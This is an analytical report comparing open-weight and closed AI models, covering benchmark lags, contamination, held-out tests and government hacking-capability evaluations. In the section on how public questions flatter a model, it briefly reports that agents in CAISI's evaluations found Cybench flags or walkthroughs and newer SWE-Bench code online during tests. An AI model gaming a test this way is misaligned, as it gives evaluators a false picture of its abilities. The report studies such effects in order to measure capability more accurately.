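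Catch-up times also fell while the leading closed laboratories were releasing models more often. SemiAnalysis gives an average of 213 days between their models in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.4 closed releases per catch-up period in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 to 3.6 in the third. Open-weight developers now match a given closed model in fewer months, but at least as many newer closed models come out in the meantime. The distance has not necessarily grown, because each release may be a smaller step than before. But a shorter catch-up time for an era's first model is weak evidence of how far open-weight models are behind its latest.

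SemiAnalysis also considers whether open-weight models look closer because closed laboratories now spend longer on safety tests before releasing a model. It argues that such delays are not new. GPT-4 was finished 218 days before its release, while SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's Fable waited at most 114 days.

It also reports that its staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on its composite. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the benchmarks, since developers can train for them by building closely similar practice tasks.

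### What an average can hide

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, objects to averages in general. A model can be close to the best on most tests and far behind on one, and a reader who sees only the average will not notice. For this reason Lambert argued against averaging test results when presenting Ai2's own Olmo models. The index figures for April 2026 are a good example. The three best open-weight models were only 6 to 8 points behind GPT-5.5 overall, but some of the parts looked quite different:

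| April 2026 | Three best open-weight models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 52 to 54 | 60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34% to 36% | 44% |
| CritPt (physics research) | 4% to 12% | 27% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 43% to 46% | 61% |
| AA-Omniscience (wrong answers cost points) | −10 to +6 | +20 |

On CritPt, GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many problems as the best of the three, so the 6-point gap would have badly understated the difference for a physicist. An average can also overstate the gap. In Amazon's figures from December, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo scored 73 and 70 on AutomationBench-AA, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a company that wants to automate office workflows might see no gap.

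Lambert also suspects that the tests in the index make open-weight models look better than they are. Leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new training tasks, and Chinese developers can buy similar ones later at a steep discount. Chinese developers can keep up on a test in the index if someone can build a training environment that resembles it. They will find it harder to keep up on newer kinds of work in fields such as law or accounting, where the data are more private. Lambert cites WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, two tests outside the index, as unfamiliar tasks on which open-weight models are far behind.

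Willison (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index in August 2026, one point less than GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters. Epoch AI calculates that a model with 27 billion parameters can run on a single gaming graphics card. Willison calls the result "truly astonishing", and small models have improved quickly. But Lambert noted in February that users had complained about an earlier Qwen model being tuned for benchmarks, and one cannot tell from a single average how much of the 52 points comes from such tuning.

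Lambert calls it naive to attribute Chinese laboratories' standing only to overfitting, and does not conclude that the index is worthless or that open-weight models are weak. In February Lambert thought the gap was holding steady at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine. This is an expert's judgement rather than a calculation, and it is at the upper end of what others have derived from the firm's data.

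In the index's defense, Artificial Analysis publishes the score on every part, so the large deficits in the table above are the firm's own figures. An average over nine or ten tests is also harder to inflate than a single benchmark, because training for one test moves the total by only a few points. Cameron says the firm checks its benchmarks against real use, for example by looking at the documents that models produce. However, one of the comparisons in the talk was between GPT-5.5 and a very small Gemma model. That shows the tests can separate a strong model from a weak one, which is much easier than measuring a gap of a few months.

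Version 5 partly answers Lambert's objection, since 60% of it is now made up of tests that developers cannot see. The gap widened when the firm introduced this version, as one would expect from Lambert's argument. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the two tests with the largest gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are both public. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by about 30 points on them. Terminal-Bench-Science was new, so developers may have had little time to train for it. The HLE-Diamond questions, however, come from a test that had been public since early 2025, so the deficit there looks like a real difference in knowledge and reasoning.

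A large deficit in points need not mean a long lag, either. When Amazon ran Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 35.7. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had led the Intelligence Index in spring, scored 6.3 and 9.0. Kimi was therefore less than about five months behind on the test where it looks weakest, unless some other closed model was already much better then.

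## Tests that developers could not see in advance

The gap between open-weight and closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index widened in October 2026, when the firm moved to mostly private tests. According to the Vietnamese news report *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (VnExpress, 2026), Sridhar Ramaswamy of the cloud company Snowflake asked whether open-weight models had really been catching up or the earlier tests had leaked.

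Two studies from May 2026 are relevant to this question. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and *How far behind are open models?* directly compared the lag on public and private tests.

### How public questions can flatter a model

Models are trained on much of the public web. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they can end up in the training data, and the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident.

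An agent (a model that uses software tools) can also look up answers during a test, and CAISI found agents doing this in its own evaluations. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, some agents found a walkthrough or the "flag" (the secret text that proves a puzzle has been solved) online. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether models can fix past bugs in open-source software, and newer versions of that software already contain the fixes. Agents could reach the newer code because CAISI had let them use the internet to install the programs they needed.

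Developers can also prepare a model for a test without seeing the answers, by training it on similar tasks. Gudibande and colleagues did this deliberately with LLaMA-13B in 2023.

NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Leaked answers raise only the accuracy on the fixed set. Training on similar tasks can raise both without improving performance on other kinds of work.

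Training for a test doesn't change the measured gap between open-weight and closed models if it helps both equally. Suppose closed models gain 2 points a month on some test. If training for the test adds 6 points to an open-weight model's score and nothing to the closed models' scores, the open-weight model will look three months closer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* gives a reason to expect open-weight models to benefit more: large closed developers probably have more varied data and more business customers, and focus less on benchmark scores.

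The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions are not public. Developers can't easily train on the answers, and agents can't find them online. But a developer who knows what kind of task the test contains can still train a model on similar tasks. Testing a closed model also normally means sending the questions to servers the evaluator doesn't control, which makes the test a little less secret each time.

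### CAISI's evaluations in 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: the January and May versions of R1, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some of the benchmarks were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

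The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, shortly after its release on the 6th of that month. It found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
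|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
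| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI did not convert these scores into months, but some of them imply a minimum lag. Kimi K2 Thinking scored below Claude Opus 4 on both hacking tests and on SWE-Bench Verified. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind on those three tests. It scored higher than Opus 4 on GPQA and the two mathematics tests.

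The table consists mainly of well-known public tests, so secrecy does not explain this contrast. The large gaps are on tasks that take many steps, as they were for GPT-4 in 2023.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: the design

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is the source of the eight-month estimate. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
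|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
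| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **Estimated rating** | | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI counts two of the nine benchmarks as held-out. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used the "semi-private" set of these puzzles, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

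CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. For the agentic tests, it gave every model the same agent software and the same budget, which was one million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens that a model writes count in full, new tokens that it reads count at 23%, and all tokens that it reads, including those it rereads, count at a further 2%.

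To combine the results, CAISI used a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch AI does. It treats each question separately, and a model with ability *θ* solves a question of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

The formula has only one parameter for each question, its difficulty, and omits the slopes that Epoch AI uses. CAISI therefore assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally well. It chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. In the fit, CAISI weights all domains equally, and all benchmarks within a domain equally.

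### What 460 points mean

V4 Pro's rating is 800 and GPT-5.5's is 1,260, each with a margin of 28 points. On CAISI's scale, 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. The 460-point difference therefore corresponds to

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

In a later report, CAISI describes the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task for every 400 points, which makes GPT-5.5's odds 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 60% chance.

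On individual benchmarks, the difference in the odds is much smaller. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, which is odds of 3.5 to 1, and V4 Pro scored 44%, which is odds of 0.8 to 1, so the ratio is about 4.5. This is consistent with the ratings, because the formula applies to single tasks, and averaging over easy and hard tasks reduces the ratio. Suppose half the tasks on a test are easy and half are hard, and a weak model solves 93% of the easy ones and 7% of the hard ones. A model with 14 times the odds on every task solves nearly all the easy ones and about half the hard ones. The weak model averages 50% and the stronger one 75%, so their odds differ only by a factor of three.

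CAISI estimated the gap in months by plotting the ratings of each country's successive leading models against time and drawing a straight line through each group. The American line is roughly eight months ahead. CAISI also found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

According to DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

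### Three tests account for the disagreement

The difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and by an average of 4 points on the other six benchmarks.

On those six, V4 Pro is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. It scores higher on four and slightly higher on average. So CAISI's data would support DeepSeek's claim of a gap of about two months if they excluded the three tests on which V4 Pro is 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6.

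These tests also have a lot of influence on the rating. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it has the same weight as the three mathematics tests together. If only the nine listed benchmarks counted, the two held-out sets would have 30% of the weight, and adding CTF-Archive-Diamond would bring the total to 50%. (The exact shares differ, because CAISI fitted its ratings to 16 benchmarks, including older ones.)

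The three tests probably count for even more, because the mathematics tests are nearly saturated. Under CAISI's formula, a question that a model has a 96% chance of solving provides about a sixth as much information about its ability as one it has a 50% chance of solving.

CAISI can reasonably reply that a test on which every leading model scores above 90% should not decide the ranking. But the eight-month estimate then depends on a few hard tests, and the 28-point margin does not show how much the rating would change if CAISI chose different ones.

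V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where the gap is largest, is also partly an estimate. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges and used the statistical model to predict its results on the rest.

### An interested government and unpublished questions

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to lead. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI dangerous.

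CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which V4 Pro happened to do badly. This is a good safeguard against selecting results, although a set chosen in advance can still favor one side. There is no obvious sign of that here. OpenAI developed two of the nine benchmarks, FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, and V4 Pro is only 5 and 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on them. CAISI also published a result in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

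CAISI might also have run V4 Pro badly. To rule this out, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That is reassuring about the basic installation, but GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, so it does not test whether the agent software and token budgets suited V4 Pro on PortBench or the hacking challenges. CAISI thinks these settings are probably why its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The settings were the same for every model, but a model that needs more tokens to finish a task would lose more from a fixed budget.

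PortBench is harder to defend because nobody outside CAISI can inspect the questions. CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description, but even a good one would not let DeepSeek check whether the tasks are fair or the scoring is correct. Any held-out test has this drawback. Publishing the questions would allow such checks, but the test would then no longer guard against contamination.

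### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most recent general evaluation in the series. It judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, while yaroslavvb calculated a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 from the Intelligence Index.

CAISI changed the tests between the two estimates, so the fall from eight months to six is not good evidence that the gap narrowed. ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro was 33 points behind, is not among the nine benchmarks in the July results. CAISI also added a second hacking test, ExploitBench, and PortBench was the only held-out test left.

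On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro scored 44%, a difference within the margin of error of about 5 points. GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, scored 80%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

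CAISI again tried to avoid putting the open-weight model at a disadvantage. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai seems to offer to users, and reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests. For the mathematics questions, it also used a prompt from Z.ai that only specifies how to lay out the answer. Without the prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. On a test where the leading models are a few points apart, that difference could change which closed model GLM-5.2 appears to match.

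NIST's list of publications includes no later general evaluation. The two newer assessments of open-weight models cover only hacking. They are *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) and a September assessment of GLM-5.3, described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

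*How far behind are open models?*, a study published on the forum LessWrong, reports results for public and private benchmarks separately, whereas CAISI combined all its tests into one rating. The study uses nine public and eight private benchmarks, with most of the data from Epoch AI's collection. It found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones.

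For most benchmarks, the researchers set thresholds at every 5% of the score. They measured the time from when the first closed model crossed each threshold to when the first open-weight model did. Each interval was one data point, dated to the open-weight model's release. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on a benchmark, the pair counted only once. The 17 benchmarks produced about 110 data points, and the researchers drew smoothed curves through them for public and private tests.

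An open-weight model that improves a lot on its predecessors can cross several thresholds at once. Suppose three closed models first reached 20% in January, 25% in March and 30% in May, and no open-weight model reached 20% until one scored 31% in October. That model adds three gaps to the data, of nine, seven and five months. Their average is seven months, although the model is only five months behind the first closed model to reach 30%.

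The study's lags therefore tend to be longer than those that count only the highest level a model reaches, such as Raschka's and yaroslavvb's. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind in one data point on ARC-AGI-2, the reply was that the model was less than ten months behind the frontier but had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months.

### Which data points to accept

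The method works as described only if someone has tested every important model on every benchmark. That rarely happens, so for each threshold the researchers had to judge whether the listed models were plausibly the first to cross it. They rejected a data point if a missing model would probably have changed the gap significantly.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made these judgements and wrote almost all the code. The researchers overruled some of its decisions, each time to accept a data point it had rejected. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also makes some of the closed models in the comparison, but it is unclear which way that would bias the judgements. The data, code and reasons for each decision are public, so others can check them or apply a different standard.

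Missing models especially affect the most recent private results. When the study came out, the ARC Prize Foundation had not tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI had, but the researchers did not want to mix CAISI's score of 46% with results from a different set-up. A reader calculated that an official score at that level would add gaps of about five months for closed models from November 2025 and eight to nine months for older ones. One of the researchers agreed and wrote that scores like this could affect the results. Including V4 Pro might have made the estimate of eight to ten months somewhat lower.

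### Faults that affect the two groups differently

Private tests also differ from public ones in how evaluators run open-weight models. To keep private questions from a Chinese developer, evaluators often rent the model from another company that promises not to store the data. Epoch AI does this for its mathematics test FrontierMath, as do the evaluation group METR and the study's researchers, who run WeirdML. Bugs or wrong settings at these hosting companies can make a model perform slightly worse than it should, and small losses are hard to detect. Such faults make the measured gap too long, especially on private tests.

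CAISI's results are less open to this objection, because it downloads the weights and runs the models itself.

Two of the eight private benchmarks, FrontierMath and its hardest section, Tier 4, are not fully private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. If that access helped OpenAI's models, closed models crossed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the estimated gap is too long.

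The two ARC-AGI tests have a similar weakness. Their semi-private questions are not available for download, but the ARC Prize Foundation has to send them to a company's servers to test a model. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models through other hosts, so any leak is more likely to help closed models. In principle, PortBench has the same asymmetry, because CAISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services but runs Chinese models on servers it controls. This would matter only if a company kept the questions and trained on them.

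The main problem with the public tests is that developers reported many of the scores themselves. About 70% of the GSM8K scores come from developers' technical reports, and most MMLU scores are also self-reported. For Humanity's Last Exam, Epoch AI's data contained almost no Chinese open-weight models, so the researchers added five scores by hand from public or developer-reported sources. Every open-weight data point on that test depends on those five scores. Since developers' own figures tend to be slightly high, the estimated gap on this test is probably too short.

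Luck can also affect the estimated gap. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to score slightly above its true ability. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross early by luck, which makes the gap look longer.

The study includes an audit of all 17 benchmarks. For six of them, a single independent evaluator had run every model under comparable conditions:

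| Public | Private |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | WeirdML |
| MATH Level 5 | SimpleBench |
| OTIS Mock AIME | METR Time Horizons |

Comparing the lags on only these six benchmarks would avoid the problems of developer-reported scores, OpenAI's access to FrontierMath and the partly exposed ARC questions. It would still not isolate the effect of keeping questions private, because the three public benchmarks cover science and mathematics, while the private ones cover unusual programming tasks, trick questions and long software tasks.

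### Is training to the test the reason?

The researchers infer from the difference that open-weight developers leave some benchmark questions in their training data, train towards the tests, or both. This is plausible, and the difference of about four months is large. The public and private curves share no benchmarks but follow much the same trend over time, which suggests that public tests still contain useful information, even if they understate the gap.

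But the difference could have other causes. The study's largest gap is in its "reasoning" category, and all three benchmarks in that category are private. If open-weight models are weaker at that kind of reasoning, the private tests would show a longer lag even if no public questions had leaked. A cleaner experiment would use public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty, and check whether open-weight models' scores fall more than closed models' on the private ones. Neither CAISI nor the LessWrong study did this.

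The closest available evidence, from CAISI's two software tests, gives little support to the idea that open-weight developers train to public tests more than closed developers do. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the held-out PortBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, scored 73% and 41%. Either both companies trained these models for the public test to about the same degree, or PortBench is harder for models at this level.

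The two tests also rank closed models differently. In CAISI's July results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench, the held-out test. This may just be because PortBench measures a skill at which GPT-5.5 is especially good, though many readers would have taken it as evidence of contamination if a DeepSeek model had dropped that much relative to a rival.

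Large gaps can also appear on public tests. V4 Pro's deficit is larger on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark, than on either held-out test. This result does not rule out that developers train to better-known tests, because a public test may be too obscure for them to train on.

Open-weight models can also do well on private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives Moonshot's model a rating of 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work. This was second only to Claude Fable 5, at 1,574, and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1,501. Kimi K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, was rated 816. Kimi K3 also met 51% of the grading criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5. It could not have scored this well by memorising answers, although Moonshot may have trained it on similar office tasks.

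A lag measured only on familiar public tests is therefore probably too short, but the evidence for why is weaker. It does not show that open-weight developers cheated, or that their models learned only the answers to benchmarks. The size of the correction also depends on the tests and models involved, so the evidence does not justify adding four months to every public estimate.

The LessWrong researchers suspect that the gap is even larger in real work. Developers train on tasks whose results a computer can check, and these tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks, including private ones. The researchers call this speculation, and their data cannot confirm it because all 17 benchmarks consist of tasks that someone could score.

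## Tests of hacking, long tasks and spatial reasoning

An open-weight model can lag further behind closed models at some skills than at others. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with the best closed models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but far behind them on HLE-Diamond. Several groups have therefore estimated the lag for one skill at a time, most often for hacking.

### Why a lag in one skill can differ from the general lag

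The gap varies between skills partly because developers train for different things. A company that sells coding tools will work harder on programming than on understanding photographs, so its models will probably be closer to the frontier in programming.

Averaging can also make the general lag shorter than the lag in any one skill. Take three invented closed models and an invented open-weight one:

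| Release date | Model | Weights | Hacking | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | closed | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| January | B | closed | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| April | C | closed | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| July | Z | open | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Z is six months behind A on hacking and six months behind B on images. It is only three months behind on the average score, because a closed model has to be good at both to lead on it, and none was before C.

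Specialised open-weight models have the opposite effect. If an open-weight model had scored 60 on hacking in April, the lag in hacking would have been three months. The net effect depends on whether more of the specialised models are open-weight or closed.

### AISI's estimate for hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of the gap in hacking ability. It found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months.

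One of AISI's two kinds of test is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest 8 typically need someone with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

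In the other kind of test, the model has to attack a simulated company network from start to finish without help. AISI reports one of these in detail, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the best closed models at hacking. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore at least seven months, so the headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

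AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also get stuck because it cannot carry out a long plan, even if it knows enough about hacking, so the longer lag on this test could reflect a general weakness at long tasks.

AISI's set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not look for the tools and settings that suit them best. AISI also gave every model the same number of tokens, regardless of price. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus 4.5 run would cover about 70 runs with V4 Pro.

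CAISI's own assessment also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, so the match between these two models is fairly well supported. The 2025 figure is harder to judge because it comes from internal tests and AISI does not list which models matched which.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The two government institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, and UK AISI and CAISI published the results on 23 July 2026. They used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores:

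| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in "The Last Ones" (average) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. The most capable closed models did so in six or seven.

The institutes did not convert these large gaps into months, and the lag could be quite short. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, was the first public model to score above 32% on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on that test, despite the 44-point difference.

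Kimi K3 got further in the simulated network than GLM-5.2, which had got about as far as Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so Kimi K3's lag on this test was probably less than eight months.

The assessment compares Kimi K3 with versions of the American models that the public cannot use. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests so that they could measure what the models can do. This is the right comparison for capability, but comparing what ordinary users can get from each model would show a smaller gap.

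The institutes call the results preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. For other models they also used tests of other hacking skills, so Kimi K3's estimate has a wider margin of error.

### Epoch AI's index of hacking skills

Epoch AI has a version of its capability index that covers only hacking. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

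Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of "6-7 months ago", which points to mid-March or April 2026. This seems to be the lag in October, not at the model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), so the lag at release would be only four to five months.

If the six to seven months were counted back from August instead, GLM-5.3 would be at the level closed models had reached in January or February 2026. AISI and CAISI had already placed GLM-5.2 there, so Z.ai would have made no progress between the two models. This is hard to believe, because GLM-5.3 had also passed Kimi K3, which was clearly better than GLM-5.2.

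A fourth study measured hacking skills by the length of the tasks that models could complete. It used 291 tasks, with time estimates from ten professional hackers. According to 4o4 AI's summary, GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

### Do the estimates for hacking agree?

The estimates in months agree fairly well. At release, the best open-weight models were about four to six months behind on AISI's short tasks, Epoch AI's index and the task-length study, and almost seven months behind in AISI's simulated network. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is compatible with these figures but doesn't test them, because it reports only scores.

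The estimates agree partly because the tests are broad. Results on single hacking benchmarks vary more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the lag on this test was zero, but both models beat it on ExploitBench. Z.ai may have had to test its American rivals with their safeguards on, which would lower their scores.

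GLM-5.3 looks weaker when it has to combine several steps. The security research firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, rate GLM-5.3 more highly. They liken it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about four months earlier, because both models can build complete attacks on their own. This similarity does not imply equal scores. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, so it is not part of the public closed frontier.

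### Do some developers hold back hacking skills?

Some developers might limit a model's hacking skills before releasing its weights, because they cannot withdraw it afterwards. Their caution would then explain part of the lag in hacking.

None of these assessments tested whether developers had deliberately limited their models' hacking skills, and what is known about the leading models gives little support to that idea. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A developer worried enough to limit the model's hacking skills would probably also have trained it to refuse such requests.

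Z.ai took the opposite approach with GLM-5.3, which it built on the same base model as GLM-5.2. It attributed every improvement to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished base model particular skills, and published the model's hacking scores. Z.ai called the hacking skills "emergent", which suggests that they came from general training in programming, while Axios describes Chinese laboratories as tuning their models for such tasks. Neither account describes an effort to limit those skills. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, but this did not reduce the model's abilities.

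The difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 shows that post-training alone can change a model's hacking score considerably. A low score may therefore mean that the developer has not yet trained the model for hacking, whether or not by choice.

The Decoder suggests another explanation for Kimi K3's weak results. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would teach a model little about hacking. This would explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests, but the evidence is circumstantial, and direct evidence would have to come from Moonshot's training data.

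### Long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each model's time horizon by running the model several times on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

METR evaluated six Chinese open-weight models in June 2025 and judged the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 to be similar to frontier models from late 2024. The table uses METR's data to measure the lag more exactly, as the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model with at least the same time horizon. It also gives the lag calculated the same way from Epoch AI's general index.

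| Open-weight model | Time horizon in minutes (interval) | First closed model at that level | Lag in months | Lag on the general index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 (9 to 35) | o1-preview | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 (14 to 51) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 31 (13 to 64) | o1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The lag on long tasks is the same as the general lag for two of the three models, and twice as long for the January version of DeepSeek-R1.

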